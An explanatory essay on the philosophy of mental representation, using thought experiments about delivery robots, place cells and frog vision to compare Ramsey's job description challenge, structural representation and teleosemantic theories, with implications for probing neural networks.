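# When an Internal State Counts as a Representation of the World

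## What is being asked when a state is called a representation

A representation stands for something else and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. A road map represents a road network, and it is inaccurate if it shows a bridge where there is none. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers also apply the word to states inside brains and computers. They say that cells in a rat's brain represent where the rat is in a maze, or that a layer of an artificial neural network represents the objects in a photograph. No one reads these internal states the way a driver reads a map, so it is not obvious what it means to call them representations. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a journal issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon find little agreement about what the term means and how scientists should use it.

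The disagreement has practical consequences for people who study neural networks and want to know whether a network has a world model, meaning an internal structure that represents the state of some part of the world, or only behaves as if it had one. Experiments can help answer that question only once it is clear what a state must do to count as a representation.

### Three delivery robots

Imagine an office building where three robots deliver post. Each travels from the mailroom around a rectangular corridor and back, and on an ordinary day nobody watching could tell them apart.

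The sensor robot steers by strips of reflective tape, one on the floor before each corner. When it passes over a strip, a light sensor on its underside fires and makes the motors turn the robot left. Nothing else inside it affects its route.

The map robot stores a floor plan in memory as a grid of squares, each marked open or blocked. It counts wheel turns to track which square it is in, and it marks a square as blocked when its bumper hits something there. A search routine finds an open path through the grid to the next office.

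The table robot keeps a record of every sensor reading and wheel count since it left the mailroom. It also holds a very long table that pairs each such history with a move. At every step it finds the row that matches its history and makes the move in that row. Its builders wrote the table by working out the right move for every history that the building can produce.

All three robots behave as if they had a model of the building. Someone who assumes that each robot knows the floor plan and wants to deliver the post will predict every turn correctly, regardless of what is inside the robots.

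A further claim is that an observer can recover a model from a system. For example, the observer can take the table robot's table and treat two histories as equivalent if the table lists the same moves after both, whatever readings come next. The observer then draws one dot for each group of equivalent histories and an arrow for each new reading that leads from one group to another. The result is a coarse diagram of the route through the building, in which two places that require the same moves from then on share a single dot. The table determines every line of this diagram, but the robot contains no diagram and never groups its histories; the observer does that. An observer can recover a little even from the sensor robot, by recording its turns for an afternoon and sketching the outline of the corridor.

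Only the map robot uses a model. Suppose workers put a barrier across the north corridor. The map robot hits it once, marks the square on its map, and from then on approaches the offices beyond the barrier from the other side. The sensor robot drives up to the barrier on every trip. The table robot's behaviour depends on the rows its builders wrote. A long enough table could reproduce the map robot's detours exactly, so philosophers use such tables as an objection to purely behavioural criteria.

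### The basic terms

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses "internal state" as a neutral term for a measured condition of a system, which may or may not turn out to be a representation. The activity of a small volume of brain tissue in a scan is an internal state, and so are the activations of the hidden units in a neural network. In the robots, the voltage on the sensor line, the grid and the stored history are also internal states.

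The map robot's grid consists of ones and zeros in a memory chip. If the grid represents the building, that physical structure is the *vehicle*, and the *content* is what it represents to be the case, for instance that the north corridor is open. The two can vary separately. A list of which offices are next to each other could have much the same content in a different vehicle, and the same ones and zeros could stand for pixels in another program. The robot's engineers know where the vehicle is because they put it there. Brain researchers have a harder time identifying vehicles, and Mace observes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that they often define them loosely, as neurons, spikes, or electrical or chemical processes.

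A state *misrepresents* the world when its content is false. Suppose the map robot bumps into a cleaner's trolley in the north corridor one evening and marks the square as blocked. The cleaner then takes the trolley away. The next morning the corridor is empty, but the robot goes the long way round because its grid falsely represents the square as blocked.

The sensor robot's errors are harder to classify. If the robot passes over kitchen foil halfway along a corridor, it turns left and hits the wall. One can describe the sensor state as representing a corner where there is none, or equally as representing reflective things in general, in which case it was accurate and the robot was unlucky. The correlation between sensor and floor gives no reason to prefer either description. Baker and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose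 it responds identically to electrical sockets that look like faces. Its activity then carries reliable information about "faces or face-like objects", and its response to the sockets is an error only if some further fact, such as the task of recognising other people, makes faces the proper content.

Researchers usually cannot read a network's states the way the engineers read the grid, so they train a *probe*, a simple function that predicts a feature of the world from the network's activations. The table robot shows that a successful probe may establish very little. The robot's stored history includes the wheel counts for each step, and their sum is the distance it has travelled since the mailroom. The most common kind of probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a probe on the stored history would locate the robot on its round almost perfectly, even though no part of the robot ever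 adds up the counts.

The probe also has to be simple for its success to mean much. Baker and colleagues note that signals from the retina already contain information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. With a complicated enough decoder, one could say that the retina represents objects.

An *intervention* changes an internal state directly to see how the output changes. For example, an engineer can switch one square of the map robot's grid from open to blocked while the corridor itself stays clear. If the robot then goes the other way round, the grid affects its route. Neuroscientists have intervened on a visual area called MT in monkeys that were judging which way a field of dots was moving. These interventions influence the monkeys' decisions, which is a large part of the case that MT represents motion.

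However, a state's effect on the output does not by itself determine what the state represents. If the engineer overwrites the last few entries in the table robot's history, that robot also changes course, because its history now matches a different row. But altering the history has only the effects that the builders wrote into the table, while altering one square in the grid affects every route that would have crossed it, including routes the robot has never driven.

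Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties: a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that other parts of the system could use, and those parts may actually use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a rat's brain may clearly register the texture of a maze's walls, but this information is normally useless to the rat when it is looking for food. It becomes useful when the rat looks for a place to climb out. Machine-learning researchers often call a state a representation if it carries information, while many philosophers require that the system actually use that information.

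### Ramsey's two questions

Use alone cannot be enough. The sensor robot uses the charge in its battery to drive its wheels, and the charge does not thereby represent anything. What has to be explained is how a system uses something *as a representation*. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of the book *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that philosophers have run this problem together with another one. Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, separates two questions:

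- What makes a physical state or structure function as a representation?
- Assuming that it is one, what gives it the particular content it has?

A compass illustrates the difference. The needle's position depends reliably on the direction of magnetic north, which explains why the needle concerns north and not, for example, the temperature. This dependence does not explain what makes the compass a representational device, since a person could understand the magnetism perfectly and have no idea how the compass functions as a representation. To explain that, one has to mention the hiker, who looks at the needle to find out which way to walk.

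Most well-known theories in this area address the question about content. They derive a state's content from reliable dependence, causal links to things in the world, evolutionary function, or the state's role among other states. Ramsey considers the question about function more urgent for science. Psychologists have no reason to call a theory representational unless they can show that some process needs a state that works as a representation. If they can show this, they may leave the origin of the state's content for later.

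Ramsey's *job description challenge* is the demand that anyone who posits inner representations specify, in physical or computational terms, what those representations do. The specification must make clear how a state's content is relevant to the way the system uses it. Biologists who posit genes similarly specify what genes do, and can then look for the biochemical structures that do it. Ramsey gives the example of a theorist who claims to have found a pump in some organ but can explain how it pumps only by saying that it absorbs a chemical. The theorist has described a sponge, so the explanation gives no reason to call the thing a pump.

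The specification is difficult to give because everyday representations, such as maps and road signs, have readers who already have minds. If an inner map needed an inner reader with beliefs and goals, the theory would have to explain that reader's mind as well, and so on without end. Ramsey takes this difficulty from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The regress seems avoidable, because in the map robot a search routine reads the grid by comparing neighbouring squares, without understanding anything.

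Ramsey asks whether treating a given element as a representation has some explanatory benefit, and sets aside two other questions as too easy. The first is whether a system can be described in representational terms. Any system can, since even a rock can be described as acting on the belief that it should sit still. The second is whether such a description is strictly necessary, and it never is, because physics can in principle describe any system without mentioning content. Ramsey's version of the challenge does not presuppose realism about content, the view that states have their contents whether or not anyone interprets them. A reader who doubts realism can read it as the question of when it is useful to regard a state as representational.

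### Two constraints on an answer

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, draws from Ramsey's discussion two constraints that any answer must meet. One, the *Pre-Theoretic Constraint*, is that the answer must fit the ordinary notion of representation, which covers memories, maps, books and hand signals. The fit need not be exact, but the role the answer describes should be, in Ramsey's phrase, "recognizably representational in nature".

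Ramsey defends this by imagining a theorist who proposes a representational theory of disease but uses "representations" to mean viruses and bacteria. Viruses do explain illness, but not by representing anything. The ordinary meaning of "representation" also justifies certain inferences. Researchers who posit representations commonly go on to explain a system's mistakes by its false representations, which they are not entitled to do if the states they have in mind cannot be false.

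Ward's *Goldilocks Constraint* is that the role must be neither too easy nor too hard to fill. Several definitions from psychology and computer science make it too easy. One counts any internal change caused by experience as a representation. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey replies that how digestion processes a beer depends on what the person ate earlier, so by this definition the beer designates the meal. For the same reason, Ramsey denies that a mere detector, such as the tape sensor, represents anything.

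An account can also err in the other direction, by relying on a reader whose understanding it does not explain or by ruling out states that scientists usefully regard as representations.

Ward applies both constraints to states that direct action as well as to those that describe the world. The ordinary notion of representation covers instructions, such as a blueprint that shows a builder where to raise a wall. The heart, by contrast, pumps blood without instructing it to distribute oxygen. Ward proposes that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different behaviours. The map robot's stored destination passes because it can produce a clockwise or an anticlockwise trip, depending on which corridors are open. The pulse that turns the sensor robot left fails because it always produces the same movement.

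### Disputes over the challenge

Not everyone accepts that scientists must answer Ramsey on these terms. Rupert, in *Representation and mental representation*, explains what makes a structure a mental representation and, as Ward reports, denies that a theoretical posit must match the ordinary notion. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the liberal usage that Ramsey criticises because nobody yet knows which properties will explain cognition, so it would be premature to exclude candidates. Baker and colleagues are pluralists who hold that, for some projects in machine learning, a state need only carry information to count as a representation. They accept that in this sense a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement.

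These replies weaken the Pre-Theoretic Constraint more than they weaken the challenge. However liberally a researcher uses "representation", the grid inside the map robot still differs from the diagram that an observer draws from the table robot's rows. Anyone who wants to predict what happens when a corridor closes, or when an engineer alters one bit of memory, needs to know about that difference, so a researcher who applies "representation" to both will need another word to distinguish them.

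Klein and Clutton (2021), in *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, raise a different doubt, about what would count as answering Ramsey. They distinguish *esoteric* semantics, which concerns the relation between a representation and the world, from *exoteric* semantics, which concerns what representations mean within a computational framework. In the map robot, esoteric semantics covers the fact that a certain square corresponds to a stretch of the north corridor, while exoteric semantics covers the fact that the search routine treats a one in that square as an obstacle. They use the distinction to identify three ways of looking to cognitive science for an answer. Two make the challenge trivial, "answerable but uninteresting", and they think the recent literature has concentrated on such readings. The reading they prefer concerns how esoteric and exoteric semantics interact.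 On that reading, answers will be case by case, and they judge that some of the cases they review meet the challenge.

The robots make it plausible that the interaction between stipulation and correspondence is what is interesting. A programmer can stipulate that ones mean "blocked" in a program with no connection to any building, and an observer can find some correspondence between the corridors and almost any sufficiently complicated state. In the map robot, the stipulation and the correspondence work together. Treating the ones as obstacles lets the robot deliver the post because the marked squares correspond to obstructed floor. If Klein and Clutton are right, a general verdict on whether neural networks represent the world is too much to expect, and the question has to be examined for a particular state doing a particular job in a particular network.

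Philosophers take four main positions on the question about function. Ramsey and others hold that only stand-ins represent, mainly map-like structures that a system uses in place of the things they stand for. Ruth Millikan, Nicholas Shea and other defenders of functional theories hold that information with the right function is enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies this view to machine learning. Dennett holds that a system has whatever representations the most successful interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that content is part of a useful way of describing a state, and that calling the state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between it and the world.

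## The view that only stand-ins represent

Ramsey and philosophers who agree with him reserve "representation" for *stand-ins* such as the map robot's grid, which the search routine uses in place of the corridors. The sensor robot's tape signal is only a *detector*, a state that some condition in the world reliably causes. Artiga (2026) calls an account "liberal" if it allows detectors to represent, and counts Ramsey, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski among the philosophers who want criteria strict enough to exclude detectors.

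### Ramsey's argument against detectors

Neuroscientists often describe a cell as representing whatever makes it fire. For example, they say that cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, represent edges, and that certain cells in a frog's brain represent flies. Machine-learning researchers reason similarly when they say a hidden layer represents a concept because it responds differently when the concept applies. Ramsey calls the idea behind such descriptions the *receptor notion*. According to *Representation Re-construed*, a paper that defends the scientists, the idea is that a state *s* represents a condition *p* if *p* regularly and reliably causes *s*.

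One problem with this definition is that it gives states strange contents. The frog's cells respond to small pellets as well as flies, so they would represent "fly or pellet". The same problem arises for the brain region that responds to sockets as well as faces.

Ramsey's main objection is about function and starts from how common reliable causation is. Fire reliably causes smoke, pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, and infections make certain immune cells multiply. If the receptor notion were right, smoke would represent fire and the firing pin would represent the position of the trigger.

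Nobody says that a gun's firing pin represents the pull of the trigger, and saying so would explain nothing. A gunsmith who knows that the trigger moves the pin and that the pin strikes the cartridge already knows everything the pin does. The pin is a *causal mediator*, a state that passes influence from input to output and whose role we can fully describe without mentioning content. Ramsey concludes that detectors in brains are causal mediators too. On his view, saying that a cell "represents" an edge adds nothing to saying that the edge makes the cell fire and that the cell then affects other cells.

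A defender of detectors can add the philosopher Fred Dretske's proposal that the state must have the function of responding to the condition. This excludes smoke and rust, which have no function, but not the firing pin, which gunmakers install because its movement depends on the trigger, or the immune cell, whose response evolved because it fights infection. Ramsey replies to Dretske that a system can exploit a state's dependence on a condition without using the state as a representation of it. Defenders of functional theories think a more detailed account of function can answer this objection.

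*Representation Re-construed* responds to Ramsey differently, by pointing out that scientists do not say that firing pins represent anything. It proposes that they ascribe representations only to systems they see as organisms, meaning systems with goals and mechanisms that produce behaviour serving those goals. Frogs clearly qualify, guns do not, and Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans in a laboratory at MIT, is a borderline case. Appealing to goals also helps with the problem of strange contents, since a frog can eat flies but not pellets.

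This fits the way scientists talk, but the paper grants that its account describes the person who ascribes a representation more than the system that has one. If a cell in a frog and a part in a gun passed on influence in exactly the same way, they would differ only in how people regard the things around them, whereas Ramsey asked what the state itself does. In defence of liberal usage, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa note that the recent success of deep learning made many people reconsider whether representations have to be symbolic, a question that earlier philosophical arguments had seemed to settle. That is a good reason to keep studying detectors, but it does not identify any representational work that they do.

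Some philosophers, such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, use the charge of triviality against inner representations in general. Artiga explains that defenders of representation appeal to structural representations to save at least some inner representations.

### Reasoning with a surrogate

The positive part of the strict view rests on *surrogative reasoning*, the philosopher Chris Swoyer's 1991 term for drawing conclusions about one thing by working on another. For example, an engineer can learn how a new wing will behave in a storm by measuring the forces on a scale model in a wind tunnel. The measurements apply to the full-sized wing because relations among the parts of the model match relations among the parts of the wing.

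A *structural representation* is a stand-in that works in this way. The definition needs a set of parts in the vehicle with a relation *R* among them, a set of parts in the target with a relation *S* among them, and a mapping *f* that pairs each part of the vehicle with a part of the target. The mapping preserves structure if, for any two parts *x* and *y* of the vehicle,

*R*(*x*, *y*) holds if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds.

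On a road map, *R* might be "a line joins these dots" and *S* "a road joins these towns". Swoyer treats the two directions of the "if and only if" separately, because a useful representation may satisfy only one. For example, a hiking map that leaves out half the footpaths is still safe to follow if every path on it exists.

Philosophers disagree about how much to demand of *R*. The psychologist Randy Gallistel requires only that relations in the target correspond to relations in the vehicle. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* contrasts this with Shea's stricter definition, which requires the relation in the vehicle to carry content. The lines on a road map satisfy both, since each line stands for a road.

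Robert Cummins, another philosopher, used the idea to explain how something inside a machine could represent without anyone reading it. In one of his examples, a toy car drives through a winding passage. Inside the car is a card with a slot of the same shape as the passage, and as the car moves forward, a pin travels along the slot and steers the front wheels. The car has no sensors, but it turns at the right places because the slot and the passage have the same shape. Cummins also distinguishes what a representation depicts from its *target*, the thing to which the system applies it. An error comes from using the card in a passage of a different shape, not from the card itself.

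Rick Grush extended the idea to models that change over time. When a person reaches for a cup, signals from the arm arrive too late for the brain to make fast corrections. Grush proposed that the brain contains an *emulator*, a circuit that receives a copy of each motor command and computes the signals that the arm is about to send. The brain can steer by the computed signals and later use the real ones to correct the emulator. It can also run the emulator while holding back the command to the muscles, which is how Grush explains imagined movement.

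Ramsey argues that representations of this kind meet the job description challenge. If a theory explains how a system solves a problem by running a model, the parts of the model must stand for parts of the problem. The search routine in the map robot only compares ones and zeros. Someone who did not know that the squares stand for stretches of floor could follow every step of the search and still not understand why it leads to the right office. By contrast, someone who follows every step from the tape signal to the motors, and knows where the tape lies, does not also need to know what the signal stands for. In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) present this account, called "S-representation", as a response to the inconsistent standards cognitive scientists use to attribute representations.

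### Four conditions and a small map

*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski 2017) and Gładziejewski's solo work develop four conditions for a structural representation. The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target; it must guide the system's actions; it must be *decouplable*, meaning it can still function when its target is absent; and the system must be able to detect errors in it.

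Suppose the map robot moves to a floor with five places and stores its map as a list of distances instead of a grid. The builders later corrupt one entry, the distance from the kitchen to the library.

| Corridor | Length in metres | Number stored | Number after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailroom to kitchen | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Kitchen to library | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Mailroom to print room | 15 | 15 | 15 |
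| Print room to library | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Library to archive | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Before the corruption, the list is structurally similar to the floor. It consists of five memory cells, one for each place, and two cells have a number between them exactly when a corridor of that many metres joins the corresponding places.

The list also guides action. To get from the mailroom to the archive, the robot adds up the numbers along each route, gets 40 through the kitchen and 50 through the print room, and sets off for the kitchen. If the robot stored the same list but steered by reflective tape, the list would be just as similar to the floor but would represent nothing for the robot.

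Some philosophers think that guiding action is enough to make an internal state a representation. Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, discusses two such theories, one by Mark Bickhard and one by Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg. He illustrates the second with a simple creature that has an internal switch with two positions, "approach" and "avoid". If food reliably puts the switch in the "approach" position, the theory implies that this position represents food. Gładziejewski objects that structures which guide action in this way need not play any recognisably representational role. Guiding action may be what representations are for, but it does not define them, just as cars are for covering long distances but not everything that does so is a car. He argues that an internal state must also correspond to what it represents.

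The list is decouplable because the robot can plan a trip while it stands in the mailroom with its motors off. It can also work out the best route around a corridor closure that never happens. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski compare two people crossing a city. One knows the way by heart and turns left at the church because the church is there, so the surroundings control each turn. The other has never visited and follows satellite navigation, so each turn depends on what happens inside the device. A detector resembles the first person in that it can only react.

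The corrupted entry shows how a false content produces a specific error. The route from the mailroom to the archive through the kitchen now adds up to 55, so the robot goes through the print room and drives 50 metres instead of 40. Trips between the mailroom and the library also become 10 metres longer. The robot's routes between the other eight pairs of places don't change. For example, it still drives straight from the kitchen to the library, because the only other route is 50 metres long. Anyone who knows that the entry stands for the length of that corridor can work all this out without watching the robot.

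The robot can detect the error and correct the entry if it drives from the kitchen to the library, because its wheels will register 20 metres where the list has 35. But if it starts every trip from the mailroom, it will always take the longer route and never discover the error, because the numbers along that route are correct. So whether a system can detect an error depends partly on what it happens to do. Bickhard argues that correspondence theories cannot explain error detection, because an animal cannot compare its representations with the world, although it can notice when an action fails. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that most real systems combine a model with detectors. The model predicts what the detectors will register, and a mismatch shows that something in the model is wrong. Predictive processing theories describe perception this way.

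Not all defenders of structural representation fully accept the strict view. In *Madness Rather than Method*, Miłkowski argues that Gładziejewski should not claim that only structural representations represent, and that one of Gładziejewski's conditions, as originally formulated, excludes biologically plausible cases. Critics such as Alex Morgan go further, arguing that detectors can meet the same conditions as maps.

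### Similarity as a cause of success

Almost any two complicated things are similar in some respect, so similarity matters only if the system exploits it. For Ramsey, a system exploits a similarity when people need to mention that similarity to understand the system's success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think this is too weak, because someone who regards content as just a useful way of talking could agree with it. They are realists about content, and they claim that similarity literally causes success.

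The argument relies on James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening on X alone would change Y. Here X is how similar the vehicle is to its target, and Y is how well the system performs the task for which it uses the vehicle. If a mechanism uses a structural representation, its performance should improve when the vehicle is made more similar to its target and worsen when the vehicle is made less similar.

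They accept that this holds only within limits. A map that reproduced every detail of a city would be too slow to use, and a statistical model that fits its data too closely predicts new cases badly. The five-place map suggests another qualification. If the builders had changed the kitchen entry from 20 to 25 instead of 35, the list would have been less accurate, but the robot would still have taken the same routes, because they change only once the entry passes 30. Performance on a given set of trips therefore falls in steps as the map gets worse, and an experimenter who tried one small distortion might wrongly conclude that similarity had no effect.

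One objection is that nobody can change similarity directly. The builders changed an entry in memory, so it seems simpler to say that the entry caused the longer trips. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that changing what a system does is different from changing whether it succeeds. Suppose that building work makes the corridor from the kitchen to the library 35 metres long. With the old entry of 20, the robot drives 55 metres to the archive via the kitchen. With an entry of 35, it drives 50 metres via the print room. The same change in memory made the trip 10 metres longer before the building work and makes it 5 metres shorter afterwards. No value of the entry is good or bad in itself, so predicting success requires knowing how well the entry matches the corridor.

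This argument applies to explaining why a system succeeds rather than how it behaves. An engineer can predict which way the robot will turn using only the numbers in memory and the routine that reads them, but to predict whether the turn will be a good one, the engineer needs to know how the numbers relate to the building. Similarly, a neural network's activations and weights determine its next output, while how well they match the world helps explain why its outputs are so often correct.

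### Place cells in rats

The standard biological example is the *place cell*, a cell in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered these cells in rats in 1971. A single place cell looks like a detector for a location. The case for calling the cells a map rests on the relations among them, because cells for nearby places tend to fire together. If *R* is the tendency of two cells to fire together and *S* is the closeness of two places, the cells have the structure the definition requires. Rats also form and keep separate maps for separate mazes.

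Place cells also fire in sequences when the rat is not moving along the corresponding path, for instance during sleep or before it chooses a route. These sequences match routes the rat could take. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski hypothesize that the rat simulates several routes to pick the shortest, much as the map robot adds up distances in the mailroom.

They also describe a thought experiment to test whether similarity causes the rat's success. Experimenters would let a rat learn a maze and then alter which place cells fire together, so that the pattern matched the maze less well. If the rat exploits the similarity, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reviews two real interventions that partly carry out such a test. In one, experimenters stimulated cells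 for a place where a rodent had previously found a reward or started a run, and the animal behaved as if it were in that place. In the other, they stimulated a reward pathway whenever a particular place cell fired during sleep. After waking, the animal headed for the corresponding place.

Stimulating place cells in awake animals shows that the cells affect behaviour, but not that relations among them matter. A cell that triggered the behaviour suited to one location would give the same result. The sleep experiment is harder to explain this way, because the animal was not in the place when it received the reward and later had to get there from somewhere else. One cell firing for the destination does not provide a route, so the animal must have combined that cell's activity with other information about the layout, as one would expect if the cell were part of a map. Distorting the relations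 between cells would still be the most direct test of whether those relations matter.

### A dispute about evidence

Most neuroscientists call a state a representation without first asking whether it is map-like. In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that researchers try to establish in practice, which the 2026 version keeps but calls "conceptual dimensions". Three of them concern the relation between a neural response *r*, the feature *s* that it may represent, and other features *n*. They use two quantities from information theory: entropy *H*, which measures how uncertain a variable is, and mutual information *I*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

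- *Sensitivity* is *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- *Specificity* is *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*), the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains.
- *Invariance* is 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*). It equals 1 if other features make no difference to the response once the feature of interest is fixed.

Their example is a brain response to the ripeness of apples. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and the response has four equally common levels, two that occur only with ripe apples and two that occur only with unripe ones. Ripeness has an entropy of 1 bit and the response reveals it perfectly, so sensitivity is 1. The response has an entropy of 2 bits, 1 of which is about ripeness, so specificity is 0.5. Invariance is 0 if the colour of the packaging determines which of the two levels possible for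 an apple's ripeness occurs, and 1 if chance does.

The remaining condition, *functionality*, is the causal requirement that later processes use the information the response carries. The best evidence for it comes from changing the response while keeping the stimulus the same.

These conditions can count against a claim as well as for it. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in a picture, and disabling them impairs judgements of number. But in one study, the number they responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items, so the neurons may represent a mixture of number and size.

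But the sensor robot's tape signal also meets all four conditions, so if these were enough, a paradigm detector would be a representation. The signal fires almost only over tape, which makes it sensitive and specific. It is invariant to wall colour, and an engineer who triggers the sensor by hand makes the robot turn left.

John Krakauer and Ramsey make a related objection to the 2024 version. As Sprevak and Fallon report, they argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate what scientists gain by positing neural representations, because scientists could explain and predict equally well in terms of causal mediators. They want a higher standard of evidence, based, for example, on how higher-level computations *consume* a state. The robots show what this could mean. Unlike the tape signal, the entry for the corridor between the kitchen and the library has no fixed effect on the wheels. The route-finding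 routine adds it to other entries and compares the totals, so the entry's effect depends on the destination and the rest of the map.

Pohl and colleagues say in the 2026 version that their framework systematises how neuroscientists study representations and is not meant to answer the philosophical question of what a representation is. This removes part of the disagreement. But they also say that the framework helps researchers determine when the evidence for a representation is strong, and Krakauer and Ramsey's objection applies to that claim. Evidence that fits a representation and a mediator equally well cannot favour one over the other, however much of it there is. Kenneth Aizawa makes a different criticism of Pohl and colleagues. He argues that scientists can justify positing a representation without first finding a state that varies with the feature, because they often posit unobserved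 states to explain behaviour.

The dispute matters for neural networks because the usual experiments on them resemble those Pohl and colleagues describe. A successful probe shows that a state is sensitive to some feature, and an intervention that changes the output is evidence that the state is functional. To meet Krakauer and Ramsey's standard, researchers would also have to determine what the later layers compute from the state. If the network uses a map, changing one element of the map should alter only the outputs that depend on that element, just as the corrupted entry changed only the trips between the mailroom and the library or archive.

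## The view that information with a function is enough

Functional theories of content accept some detectors as representations. Their defenders agree with Ramsey that reliable causation is too common to make a state a representation. They also require the state to have the *function* of carrying information about some condition, and the system to use the state because it carries that information. Most are realists about content and hold that whether something in a frog's brain represents a fly depends on the frog and its history.

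The notion of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. According to the *selected-effects* theory, this makes pumping the heart's function. A diseased heart that no longer pumps still has this function but fails to perform it. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the most influential theories of representation, called *teleosemantic* theories, account for error in the same way. A state misrepresents when it has the function of carrying certain information but fails to carry it.

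### Dretske on learning

Dretske's account, in the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), starts from a strict definition of information. As Rupert sets it out, the activation of a state *v* carries the information that *i* if

P(*i* | *v*) = 1,

where *i* is the smallest range of conditions such that at least one of them must hold whenever *v* is active. Suppose a farmhand has an inner state that becomes active at the sight of a cow, but also, 5 times in 100, at the sight of a horse in bad light. The probability of a cow given the state is 0.95, so the state does not carry the information that a cow is present. It carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present. Information in this sense is never false, because anything that can activate the state goes on the list. Dretske therefore denies that carrying information is enough for representation.

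Learning makes error possible. Suppose the state sometimes causes the farmhand to fetch a milking stool. The stool is useful when the animal is a cow, and this success strengthens the connection between the state and the action, which doesn't happen when the animal is a horse. The connection therefore exists because of the cows, and the state acquires the function of indicating cows even though horses can still activate it. The next time a horse does, the state misrepresents the horse as a cow.

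Dretske uses the same history to explain how content affects behaviour. When an opera singer's voice shatters a glass, the meaning of the words plays no part. A brain state's physical properties also seem enough to move a muscle, whatever the state means. Dretske accepts this and calls the state a *triggering cause* of the movement, which is close to what Ramsey calls a causal mediator. Content matters to the *structuring cause*, which explains why the state leads to this movement rather than another. The farmhand's state leads to a milking stool rather than a saddle because cows were present when the connection formed.

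Suppose the builders of the sensor robot disconnect its tape sensor from the motors. They let it try various moves whenever the sensor fires, and strengthen the moves that take it round a corner. After training, it turns left at the tape, just as it did when the builders wired it by hand. If it then crosses kitchen foil and hits the wall, Dretske can now say that its signal was false, because foil played no part in forming the connection.

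However, every strip of tape in the training corridor lay in front of a corner, so the training history doesn't determine whether the signal's function is to indicate tape or corners. If a strip is later placed in the middle of a corridor, the signal is accurate on the first reading and false on the second.

### Millikan on consumers

Millikan determines a state's content by looking at the mechanism that uses the state, which she calls its *consumer*, rather than at what causes the state. The consumer has its own function, which past consumers managed to perform only when certain conditions held. The state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why selection preserved the consumer.

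One of Millikan's examples is the beaver, which slaps its tail on the water when something alarms it. Other beavers hear the splash and dive. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger. It would still represent danger even if 19 out of 20 splashes were false alarms. A needless dive does a beaver little harm, while a missed predator may kill it, so selection can preserve a signal that is usually wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a state that detects predators may likewise produce many false positives for good reason.

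The splash also directs the other beavers to dive. *Mental Representation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, credits Millikan with a common distinction between *indicative* content, which informs a recipient, and *imperative* content, which concerns what to do. Millikan thinks many simple signals have both.

### Shea on tasks

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) still derives functions from history but counts recent history as well as evolution. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, sets out the theory's main commitments. A system has a *task function* if it produces some outcome in a range of circumstances and natural selection, learning or deliberate design has stabilised its production of that outcome. To perform the task, the system relies on internal states that stand in an *exploitable relation* to relevant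 features of the environment. The relation can be a correlation, as with a detector, or a structural correspondence, as with a map. The system must also process these states in a way that suits the relations, so that its internal steps carry out an algorithm for the task.

The map robot's task function is delivering post, which its builders designed it to do. The bumper signal correlates with obstacles, the grid corresponds in structure to the corridors, and the search routine combines the two to find a route. On Shea's account, both the signal and the grid can represent. It is enough that the states and the steps between them explain how the robot manages to deliver the post. Unlike Millikan, Shea does not require that a consumer fix the content of each state.

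Burnston accepts most of this but objects to the further assumption that each stage of the algorithm has its own physical vehicle. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex respond to several features of a task at once. Neuroscientists treat the firing rate of each cell as one dimension of a space, so the activity of 200 cells at a given moment is a point in a space of 200 dimensions. They use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the point varies most. The features of the task appear in how the point moves, and no separate group of cells corresponds to each feature. Burnston concludes that contents can have real vehicles even if each content doesn't have a separate one. Artificial networks also spread information over many units, so researchers who apply Shea's theory to them should not expect to find one unit for each content.

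### What the frog's cells represent

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at MIT described cells in the frog's eye that fire when a small dark object moves across the frog's field of view. A frog turns and snaps at such an object, even if it is a pellet, but ignores a dead fly lying still. Philosophers have used the case ever since to compare theories of content. Three descriptions of what the firing represents fit the frog's normal life about equally well, but they differ on when the frog's visual system makes an error.

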